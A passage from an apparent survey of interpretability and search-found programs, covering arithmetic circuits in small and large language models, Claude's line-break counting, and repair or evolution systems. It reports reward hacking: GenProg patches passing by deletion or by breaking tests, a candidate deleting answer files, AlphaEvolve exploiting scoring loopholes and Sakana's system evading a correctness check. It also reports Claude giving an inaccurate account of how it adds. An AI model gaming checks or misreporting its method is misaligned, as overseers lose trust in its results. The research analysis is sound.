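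Shorter chains are much more common, and the rule fails with only two columns that sum to 9. A carry from the units through the next two columns has probability 0.45 × 0.1², or about 1 in 222. Quirke and Barez found that the network uses a different, more accurate procedure for the first two digits of the answer, but they did not determine how it works. If the network used the three-column rule for every digit, chains starting in the tens or hundreds would also cause errors, and the total would be about 1 in 74. Even at the lower rate, an ordinary test of a few thousand sums should contain some errors if the three-column rule is right. The test would not explain them, but we can work out from the rule exactly which sums to check.

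The evidence for the rule is fairly good but incomplete. Disabling the head that handles a digit's own column raised the loss on sums without carries from 0.05 to 3.7, while disabling either of the other two heads raised it only to 0.08. A second network, with a different seed and answer format, had the same strengths and weaknesses. However, Quirke and Barez did not test their idea that the final units memorise an answer for each of the 60 combinations of the three heads' outputs.

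They also give no error rate for sums with long chains, although they report high losses on them. Their final losses by type of sum don't show the problem, because the type that includes these chains also includes easier sums such as 45 + 55 and has the lowest loss. They had also added extra chains to the training examples, so a lack of such examples doesn't fully explain the failure.

### Brackets counted by averaging

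Most transformers are hard to interpret because nearly every unit connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to avoid this problem by training transformers in which most weights had to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers trained the models to predict Python code, then tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers.

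For each task, the researchers searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They fixed the activity of everything else at its average value, so it carried no information about the particular input. These parts, which they call circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted code equally well. Destroying a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance on its task.

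One of the tasks was to finish a list with a single closing bracket, or with two if the list was inside another list. The textbook procedure keeps a count, adding 1 for every opening bracket and subtracting 1 for every closing bracket. The model's circuit works differently:

1. It marks every opening bracket.
2. An attention head gives equal weight to all the earlier text, and so computes the average of these marks.
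3. A second head compares the average with a cut-off, and the model writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. In a simplified example, one opening bracket among 8 symbols gives an average of 0.125 and two give 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.2 separates the two cases correctly. But two opening brackets among 32 symbols give an average of only 0.06, which is lower than the average for one among 8.

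Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and the complete model did write one bracket where it needed two. They also predicted that stray opening brackets in a comment before a simple list would raise the average too far, and these brackets did make the model write two brackets where it needed one. Making the list longer also caused errors in ordinary transformers of similar ability. This suggests that those models average too, although the researchers did not examine their circuits for this task.

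This is one of the best cases of a shortcut found by reading. The circuit is short enough to follow from the brackets to the answer, and predictions based on it turned out to be right. However, sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. The researchers also chose three tasks for close reading because their circuits looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

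Later work supports the idea that sparse models are easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of sparse models' non-zero weights can be interpreted individually, a far larger fraction than in ordinary models.

### Why one part can mislead

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) argues against reading networks piece by piece, based on two-layer transformers that generate correctly nested brackets of several types. The textbook procedure for this task keeps the open brackets in a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top, and each closing bracket has to match the top one and removes it. A researcher might therefore expect a network's attention to go to the most recent bracket that is still open.

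The networks usually had other attention patterns. Only the brackets that are still open affect which closing bracket may come next, so completed pairs must have no effect on the prediction. A network can ignore them, as a stack does, or make the two halves of each pair cancel out. The paper proves that, under an assumption about the first layer, such a network predicts as well as possible at every length exactly when its attention meets a certain balance condition. Both stack-like patterns and very different ones can satisfy this condition.

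An attention pattern that looks nothing like a stack is therefore no evidence that the network is doing the task badly. A familiar pattern in one part of the network can also mislead, because it is weak evidence of what the other parts do with it. The balance condition is more useful, because it applies to the whole calculation. Networks trained with an extra penalty for breaking it did better on longer strings.

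This objection weakens Liu and colleagues' reading of the wall-finding heads the most, because the evidence for it is that the heads' attention patterns look right. Quirke and Barez also started from attention patterns, but they disabled the heads to see what would happen. The objection weakens Gao and colleagues' reading the least, because they followed the calculation to its answer and then tested for the failures it implied.

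### Reachability read off from distance

Graph networks make it easier to check a whole calculation, because their design resembles some textbook algorithms. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links between some of them. A graph network keeps a list of numbers for each node and updates it in rounds, using the lists of neighbouring nodes.

The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which finds shortest distances from a starting node, works in rounds too. It begins with a distance of 0 for the starting node and a very large number for all the others. In each round, it updates every node by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the link between them and keeping the smallest total. Breadth-first search spreads out from the starting node in the same way, but it ignores lengths and only records which nodes it has reached.

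In *MINAR*, He, Jenne and colleagues (2026) trained a graph network to do both tasks at once, with two rounds of updates. The training graphs had at most six nodes. On 300 test graphs, some with up to 200 nodes, the network correctly classified every node as reachable or unreachable. This is a demanding test by the usual standards, because the test graphs were so different from the training graphs.

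To find the connections that mattered most, the researchers then gave the network altered inputs, estimated how much each connection contributed to the change in its answers, and built a circuit from complete paths between input and output. Just 11 of the 18,432 connections were enough to compute the distances and classify 98.3% of nodes correctly. Without those 11, the network classified all nodes as reachable, which was correct for 82.0% of them.

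The circuit does not carry out a separate breadth-first search. It computes the distance and then applies this formula:

reachability score = 2.6463 − 0.2927 × internal distance

A positive score means that a node is reachable. Nodes that the network cannot reach in two rounds keep their large starting distance of about 1,000, so their scores are far below zero. Nodes a short distance away have positive scores. Four more networks trained from different starting points all learned the same circuit with different units.

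The network that computed only distances had needed 10 connections, so this one handled the second task with only one more. Training also penalised the total size of the weights, which probably favoured sharing the calculation over learning a second one.

The formula implies an error that the test did not reveal. The score reaches zero at an internal distance of about 9.04, so the network should classify any node beyond that as unreachable, even one with a direct link. The internal distance may be on a different scale from the lengths in the graph, so the exact cut-off in the graph's units is unclear. He and colleagues call this a shortcut that even a large test on unfamiliar graphs could not detect, but they did not try to trigger the error. Multiplying every length in a graph by 100 would be an easy way to try, because it should push many nodes past the cut-off without changing which ones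 are reachable.

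## How language models do arithmetic

A large language model learns some arithmetic while learning to predict text on almost any subject. Nobody can read a whole model of this kind, but several teams have read the parts it uses for sums. These parts contain circles like those in networks trained only on modular addition, along with narrow rules and rough estimates. In one case, the model's description of its method was quite different from the method researchers found inside it.

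Language models read text in chunks called tokens. Llama 3, a family of open models from Meta, has one token for every whole number from 0 to 999. It receives 226 as a single symbol, so it has to learn from text that 226 is even and comes after 225.

### Many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model matter, they replaced one part's activity with its activity on a different arithmetic prompt and measured how much the answer's probability changed. In the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operation to the last position in the prompt. Simple units called neurons, in the second half of the network, then produce the answer at that position.

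The researchers checked this by fixing every part of the model at its average activity except the parts they had identified. Those parts scored 0.96 on a scale where 0 is a model with every part fixed at its average and 1 is the intact model. About 200 units per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for a high score.

They then plotted each unit's activity for pairs of numbers up to 300. Many of the plots showed a simple pattern. One unit is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of those results. Another favours results with a 6 in the tens place, such as 164 and 463. From these plots, they drew up five types of rule:

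- a number or result lies in a certain range
- it leaves a certain remainder
- it has certain digits in certain places
- the two numbers are the same
- the result is one of a few particular values (for division only)

A program matched units to rules. For example, it assigned a rule covering 1,000 prompts to a unit if at least 600 of the unit's 1,000 strongest responses were to those prompts. For rules about the result, it also checked which answers the unit promoted. A unit could match several rules. For each operation, the program found at least one rule for 91% of the 3,200 most important units.

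A label is therefore only a rough description, since up to 40% of a unit's strongest prompts can break the rule. Switching units off gives better evidence. Removing all the units for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts it covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other prompts fell by less. The researchers also used the rules to predict which units the model would need for a particular sum. In Pythia, removing 25 of these units per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. Removing the same number of randomly chosen important units lowered accuracy much less.

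Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Narrow rules can pick out an exact answer if there are enough of them. For 226 − 68, for example, three rules could require the result to be between 150 and 180, to be even, and to leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three, and a fourth rule, for a 5 in the tens place, leaves 158.

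Together, the rules don't always produce the right answer. The 8-billion-weight Llama 3 got 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. The problems it got wrong had more matching units, on average, than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected them to have too few. In total, the units gave the right answer slightly less support on those it got wrong.

### Numbers on a helix

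In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark first studied how models represent numbers. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and versions of Pythia and Llama 3.1, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. In all three models, a number's representation was close to a combination of four circles and a straight line. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, where the period is how far one counts before returning to the same point on the circle. A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and the researchers call the whole structure a helix.

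Adding two numbers means adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it says about the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Its last two digits are 95 |

The circle with period 100 could give the last two digits by itself, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it. As in the small networks, extra circles make the answer more reliable, because neighbours are 36° apart on the circle with period 10. Numbers that differ by 100 are at the same point on every circle, so the model needs something else, such as the line, to distinguish 95 from 195.

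To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number and inserted activity for the right one. At the best layer, the real activity raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Activity calculated from the helix raised it by 7.21, and activity calculated from a smooth curve with the same number of terms but no waves raised it by 3.09. This is good evidence that the model uses the waves.

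The evidence about how the models add is weaker. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last position, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They call this method the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the Pizza method would also put the sum on a circle. They acknowledge that the models may use other methods too. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

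### How the two accounts fit together

For addition, the two accounts probably describe much of the same computation, though they sound incompatible. If a unit's activity follows a wave with period 10 in the sum, its plot looks like a rule for sums with a particular last digit. A wave with period 2 looks like a rule for even or odd sums, and part of a wave with period 100 looks like a rule for sums within a range.

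In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that 28 units in layer 18 of Llama 3.1, about 0.2% of the layer, add numbers. The units form separate groups, and each group computes the sum's position on a circle with one period, such as 2, 5 or 10.

The researchers had set out to study questions such as which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same units as for ordinary sums, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this rather than move six places round a circle, even though it represents the months in one. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from the August question into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. All the periods they identified divide 100, so 14 and 114 are at the same point on every circle with one of those periods.

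This reading also helps explain some of the model's mistakes. In 63% of tests on month questions that the model had answered wrongly, the copied activity gave the correct sum (for example, 30 for twenty months after October). The model could add but had trouble turning the sum back into a month. However, the researchers had to make the waves ten times stronger to steer the model's answers reliably, so other parts of the model probably matter too.

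The accounts overlap less for other operations. Nikankin and colleagues found a subtraction unit for multiples of 8, which matches none of the four circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark compared the helix with a general statistical summary of the same size and found that the helix captured less of what the model uses to divide, to multiply by 1.5 and to solve a simple equation.

Many of the narrow rules may also describe how the model outputs a sum rather than how it calculates one. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the rule-matching program to three Llama 3 models, using sums written as symbols, computer code and word problems. Among the addition units that the largest model used in all three formats, nearly four-fifths of the labels for symbolic sums described the result rather than the numbers being added. A unit that is active when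 the result ends in 5 may be responding to a sum that earlier layers have calculated.

Naganna and colleagues' main finding is that the formats share a small set of important units. When the model got a symbolic sum wrong but the same sum right in code or words, they copied the shared units' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Doing this for about 50 units per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. They take this to mean that the model fails because the same units are in a different state. But these units promote particular answers, so copying their activity may just copy the right answer. The units' labels were also less stable than the paper's summary suggests. Only 54% of the shared addition units had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats, and the average for the four operations was 31%.

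### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Units in large models are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate the units' effects with 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers could then graph which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

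For 36 + 59, the graph shows two paths. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, and then to a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which works like an entry in a memorised table of one-digit sums, leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

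Together, the two paths give 95, because that is the number ending in 5 closest to 92. This works whenever the estimate is off by less than 5. If it is off by more, the answer will have the right last digit but be wrong by 10 or more. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate of the whole sum already includes the carry.

The method uses a rough range and an exact last digit, similar to the components found in the open models. It is an unfamiliar but correct algorithm if the range is always accurate enough, though tracing one sum cannot establish that.

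The researchers found that the same table feature was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped Claude predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998. This test matters because it changed Claude's own answer, whereas the graph describes only the replacement model.

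The replacement model does not reproduce Claude's activity perfectly, so the graph includes error terms that nobody can interpret. It also takes Claude's attention patterns as given. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say they chose their examples from these successes, and that even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

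### Asking the model how it did it

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of features as before.

Anthropic's explanation is that Claude learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, mostly written by people who carry the 1. Training also shaped how it adds, but did not require that method to match the explanations. Anthropic compares this to people not knowing every detail of how their own brains work.

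Claude's explanation is therefore poor evidence about its method. One would expect a model trained on human explanations to give it whether or not the model carries the 1. This is a single example, and Claude might also do some carrying that the researchers missed, since the graph is incomplete. But the explanation left out the rough estimate, which was a large part of what they found.

The example also concerns an explanation that the model gave after answering. Steps that a model writes down before answering are different, because it can use them to work out the answer. Even so, asking a model how it reached an answer can't replace examining its internal computation.

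### Counting characters

Many documents have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts text has to predict where each line ends. People can see when they are running out of room, but Claude receives only tokens, which do not come with character counts. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks.

In one of their examples, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42, but the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop. Claude has to start a new line, which it does in roughly these steps:

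1. Attention heads in the first layer estimate how many characters the line has so far. They use the number of tokens since the last line break, multiply by an average length of about 4 characters, and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Heads in the next layer refine the estimate.
2. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines. The model represents both quantities as positions along curves, and each head rotates one curve so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full.
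3. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word that the model is about to write.

One head is not enough for the second step because it would give similar results for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different rotations can distinguish the two counts. The researchers also changed the count inside the model by inserting the average activity for other counts, which changed whether Claude started a new line.

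The researchers then looked for text that would disrupt the count. The heads that count characters normally look back to the last line break, but in other kinds of text, some of them look back to the string @@. Records of code changes use this string as a marker, and it may make sense to restart the count there, but the string has no meaning in ordinary prose. When the researchers put @@ into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads looked back to it as well, and Claude no longer reliably predicted the line break.

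Any odd string might have confused the model, so the researchers tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. With most pairs, a line break remained the most likely prediction. The few that seriously disrupted this prediction were mostly code or separators, such as >> and ||. Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more. Claude also made mistakes when the researchers asked it directly which of two lines was shorter. It seemed to judge a line containing @@ by the text after the marker, as one would expect if the count restarts there.

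This is the clearest case of a shortcut found by reading a large model. Restarting the count at @@ is useful in records of code changes but wrong in prose, and few people would have thought to test for it without knowing which heads do the counting. Gurnee and colleagues did not work out how Claude determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words made of several tokens.

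### Other models and longer numbers

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of this work on open models, using text with lines of up to 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted 12% to 20% of the line breaks, while the Gemma 2 models predicted 71% to 78%. A Pythia model with 410 million weights predicted 64%, far more than the largest GPT-2 model, so size alone does not explain the difference. T-Tech suspects the training text matters more.

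In the better models, the character count again followed a smooth curve, but it was easiest to read somewhere between layers 3 and 18, whereas Claude had an accurate count after the first two layers. T-Tech only measured where the information was available. It did not test whether the models use it as Claude does, or whether @@ misleads them.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that all language models have waves in their representations of numbers, but that similar-looking waves can function in fundamentally different ways in different models. When a model is trained to add single-token numbers, the representation it learns can depend on the optimizer, the program that adjusts its weights.

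Most of the arithmetic studies also use numbers short enough to fit in one token, whereas a model that reads each digit separately has to combine the digits. *Close enough?* (2026) describes a study that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, as in the small addition transformers, even in some models that read a three-digit number as one token. It also describes an account of how models add numbers of around ten digits, in which noise in the carry signal tends to make answers off by one. A poor estimate in the two-path method would instead cause errors of 10.

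Newer models have overtaken all the ones in the arithmetic studies. Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old, and the 2026 papers on Llama used models that Meta released in 2024. The studies mostly concern sums that a model answers at once, so they provide little evidence about models that write out their working first. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them could widen as models grow. A good way to find out whether a current model still uses the two-path method would be to trace 36 + 59 in it and then check sums for which the rough estimate should be least accurate.

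## Programs found by search and read as source code

Some methods search for a program directly, so they return source code that nobody has to reverse-engineer. A second program scores each candidate, usually by running it on test cases. Researchers who read the highest-scoring candidates have often found a fault in the scoring program or a gap in its test cases.

### Patches that delete code

GenProg is a system that repairs faulty software automatically. It starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes many altered copies by deleting code and by copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It favours the copies that pass more tests, alters and recombines those, and stops when one passes every test. The resulting change is called a patch. GenProg's developers reported patches for 55 of 105 bugs in real software, including the PHP and Python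 languages.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the 414 patches behind this result. Only 110 gave the right output on every test input, and only 5 were correct, repairing 2 of the 105 bugs. Of the 110 patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or inserting one instruction that exits a function or the whole program early.

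The 304 patches that gave wrong output on their own tests were exploits, because GenProg accepted them only through flaws in the scoring. Many were for libtiff, a library for handling image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not check the image it produced. These 73 scripts let through 137 bad patches. For PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP. A patch could therefore break the script that tested it, and the scoring program counted some of the resulting crashes as passes.

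The other wrong patches were shortcuts, giving the right output on every test input but failing on other inputs. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature was enough to pass. One libtiff bug was in a check for numbers too large to store. In a test, the check rejected something it should have accepted, but no test required it to reject anything. The patches removed the check, reopening a security hole that could let a remote attacker run code on the user's computer. To back up their reading, Qi and colleagues provided a failing test for every wrong patch.

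They also built a system called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found patches that actually passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. GenProg's more elaborate search therefore gave it no advantage on these bugs. Kali's 3 correct patches also show that deleting code is sometimes the right repair, so a reader who sees a deletion still has to work out what the deleted code was for.

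### Two patches for the same six tests

Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured how well GenProg's patches did on tests it had not used. They took faulty homework from an introductory programming course, in which each of six small assignments had two separately made sets of tests. GenProg used the instructor's tests and found patches for 466 of 778 faulty programs. The median patch passed only 75% of the other set. If a program had already passed most of its tests, the patch was more likely to break something in the other set than to fix something. More thorough tests produced better patches. The students overfitted too, and GenProg did no worse than they did.

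In one assignment, students had to write a program that returns the median of three numbers. One student's program failed when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second, as in 8, 2, 6. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg this program and six automatically generated tests, and printed two of the patches it found.

With the first patch, the program returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than the first, and there the third number happens to be the median. For (6, 2, 8), the program returns 8 instead of 6. Of the six possible orders of three different numbers, the student's version failed on one and the patched version fails on two.

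GenProg found the second patch from a different seed. It keeps the student's conditions and adds an instruction to return the third number if none of them applies. The patched program is correct on every input. If a number equals one of the others, the program returns it immediately, which is right because a value shared by two of the three numbers is the median. Going through the six possible orders shows that the program is also right when the numbers all differ. Smith and colleagues considered the added instruction reasonable but thought that immediately returning a number equal to another was a mistake.

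| Input | Median | First patch returns | Second patch returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 (one of the six tests) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Both patches have perfect scores, so the scores give no reason to prefer either. Anyone who can read a little C can tell the patches apart in a few minutes. The example also shows that readers make mistakes, even with a program of about ten lines.

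A repair system is more likely to find a shortcut than a correct patch because there are many more shortcuts. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), Long and Rinard studied the patches that two newer repair systems could produce. These typically included at most one correct patch per bug, while wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common. Le, Thung and colleagues found that repair systems that instead derive patches from a logical analysis of the program also overfit.

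### Does a row hold more ones than zeros?

A solution can be short, exact and still very hard to read. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, gives a good example from the 1990s. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update at once at each step. In their version, the row's ends join to form a ring, and a cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its three nearest neighbours on each side. These seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a table of 128 next values, one for each pattern.

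The task was to turn the whole row to 1s if it started with more 1s than 0s, and to 0s if it started with more 0s. An ordinary program can do this easily by counting, but it is hard for a cellular automaton because each cell has access to only seven cells. An obvious rule, in which each cell takes the majority value among those seven, scored zero because the row settles into separate stretches of 1s and 0s that never change.

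The researchers searched for better rules with a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding. It scored 100 rules on random rows of 149 cells, kept the best 20, and made 80 new rules by combining pairs of those and changing a few entries at random. It repeated this for 100 generations. They ran the whole search 300 times and found three kinds of rule:

- In 11 runs, the best rules gave the same answer for almost every row.
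- In 280 runs, they expanded blocks.
- In 9 runs, they passed signals along the row.

One block-expanding rule turns the row to 1s unless it finds at least eight adjacent 0s, in which case it expands that block until 0s fill the row. This works fairly well because long blocks of 0s are more common in rows with many 0s. Rules of this kind scored about 90% during the search, when the proportion of 1s varied widely between rows. They scored about 65% on rows in which every cell was equally likely to be 0 or 1, so that the two counts were usually close.

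Reading the rules also explains why they fail on longer rows. By a standard calculation, a block of eight 0s appears in about 26% of random rows of 149 cells and about 86% of random rows of 999 cells. Such a rule therefore classifies most long rows as having more 0s, whether or not they do, and is right about half the time. The table shows the share of random rows that five of the evolved rules classified correctly.

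| Rule | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always answers "more 0s" | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Expands blocks of 0s | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Expands blocks of 1s | 64.3% | 51.3% | 50.2% |
| Passes signals, using a checkerboard | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |
| Passes signals, using stripes | 76.6% | 68.7% | 64.1% |

The signal-passing rules compare the sizes of neighbouring regions. In the better of the two, each part of the row first turns to 1s or 0s according to its local majority. A boundary with 1s on the left and 0s on the right stays still. At a boundary with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, a checkerboard of alternating 0s and 1s appears and spreads in both directions at the same speed. It reaches the far end of the smaller region first and cuts that region off, so the larger region can expand. The process repeats between larger and larger regions until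 one value fills the row.

Nobody could have seen this by looking at the table's 128 entries. Crutchfield and colleagues printed each step of the row below the previous one to get a picture of the whole process, then filtered out the regular regions, leaving only the moving boundaries. They say that it is difficult, if not impossible, to explain a rule's mistakes from the table alone. Someone who has only a network's weights is in much the same position.

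The block-expanding rules are clearly shortcuts. The signal-passing rules are closer to an unfamiliar algorithm, but they aren't correct either. Mathematicians have proved that no rule of this kind can give the right answer for every row of every length, and the best rules found so far that look at seven cells are right on only about 85% of random 149-cell rows.

This kind of search seems to find block expansion most easily. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, an earlier paper on the same task, reports similar rules in every run. These rules sometimes failed by expanding a block of 1s in a row that had more 0s than 1s, and sometimes by expanding the right block too slowly to finish in time. Other researchers later found better rules with different methods, according to *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007). One method was coevolution, in which the test cases evolve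 along with the candidate rules and so tend to become harder.

### Exploits that the code explains

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search, several of them about programs. In one, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg's patch made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

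Another scoring program compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly still broken. One candidate had deleted the answer files, and without them the scoring program gave every candidate full marks. Reading another candidate's code would have shown that it didn't work, but not why it had scored so well. To find that out, someone had to look at the scoring program and at what had happened to its files.

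In 1997, Feldt evolved programs to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. A good program had to stop the plane without putting too much force on the plane, the cable or the pilot. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, which made Feldt suspicious. They braked so hard that the force was too large for the simulator to store. The stored number rolled over and sometimes came out as zero, which the scoring program treated as a perfectly gentle landing.

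A solution with a suspicious score can be correct rather than an exploit. Hodjat was testing a system that evolves sets of rules, on a task of choosing which of several inputs to pass on. One solution had fewer rules than the task seemed to need. The researchers expected to find a bug in the scoring, so they tried the solution on every possible case, and it was right on all of them. They then found from the code that the software applied the rules in a fixed order, and that the solution relied on this order for part of its logic. The algorithm was unfamiliar but correct, though it might fail in software that applied the same rules in a different order.

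These stories are in the collection because they surprised people, so they say little about how often searches produce exploits.

### Search guided by language models

GenProg changes code more or less at random, whereas AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, has a language model write the changes. It shows the model some of the best programs so far, asks for improved versions, runs them through a scoring program that the user supplies, and repeats. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution to most of them and improved on several.

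They also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of finding real solutions. Some loopholes arose because the scoring program checked only a limited number of points when a condition had to hold at infinitely many. For example, if a problem requires a function that is positive everywhere and the program checks it at a thousand points, a function that dips below zero between those points can get a score that no legitimate function could reach. Other loopholes arose because the scoring relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models.

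One problem that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve shows how a search can find a shortcut even when the scoring is accurate. The problem, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. For a grid with 2,025 squares on each side, an easy construction uses 4,048 tiles, but the best one uses only 2,112. The researchers asked for a program that works for a grid of any size, but they scored it only on grids whose side length is a perfect square, such as 36 or 2,025.

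AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for every perfect square. When the researchers ran one of them on all sizes, it was optimal for only some of the others. They note that the best construction for perfect squares differs slightly from the best general one, and the scoring did not reward the general one. They suggest scoring other sizes too, but had not yet tried it.

A surprising result can also mean that the researchers were wrong. In another problem, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of numbers make a certain inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve to confirm this by finding polynomials that ruled out all the other pairs, but it could rule out only nearly all of them. When the researchers inspected the polynomials it had used, they realised they had overlooked one of the problem's conditions, that the roots of each polynomial must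 add up to zero. Tang has since proved the corrected inequalities.

Readable code is most useful when it leads to a proof. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small such a set can be in spaces with finitely many points. Georgiev and colleagues scored AlphaEvolve's programs on many such spaces at once to encourage general constructions. In three dimensions, one program slightly improved the best known bound for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Another AI system, Deep Think, worked out a formula for the size of the sets and proved it, which ruled out failures on untested primes. A third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check.

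Reading the source code won't work for every program AlphaEvolve writes. On most of the problems, Georgiev and colleagues had it evolve programs that search for a good mathematical object rather than construct one directly. They say these search programs are not easy to interpret. This matters less here because anyone can check the object without understanding how the program found it.

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, had a more public failure in February 2025. It announced a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics chips in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. Sakana reported that some tasks ran 10 to 100 times faster. Because Sakana had published the code, outside programmers could try it, and they quickly found that some of the fastest programs did not do what they were supposed to do. Sakana then acknowledged that its system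 had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in a number of cases let a program avoid the check for correct answers.

### Networks turned into Python

Researchers can also turn a trained network into code. Michaud, Liao and colleagues did this in *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024) for small recurrent networks, which they trained on 62 simple tasks. Their software simplified each network, converted its internal states into whole numbers or bits, and searched for short formulas that describe how each state leads to the next. It wrote the result as a Python program.

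The Python programs solved 32 of the tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 could not solve when asked to write the code. The program for adding binary numbers uses the method people learn at school. It adds one place at a time and keeps the carry in a variable, so it doesn't lose carries the way Quirke and Barez's small transformer did.

Code of this kind needs a little more caution than a program found by direct search, because it only describes the network that ran. Converting the states to whole numbers removes small errors, so the Python program could be right on inputs where the network would fail. The method gave no working program for the other 30 tasks, whose networks may well be the ones that use less familiar procedures.

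### Repairing the scoring program

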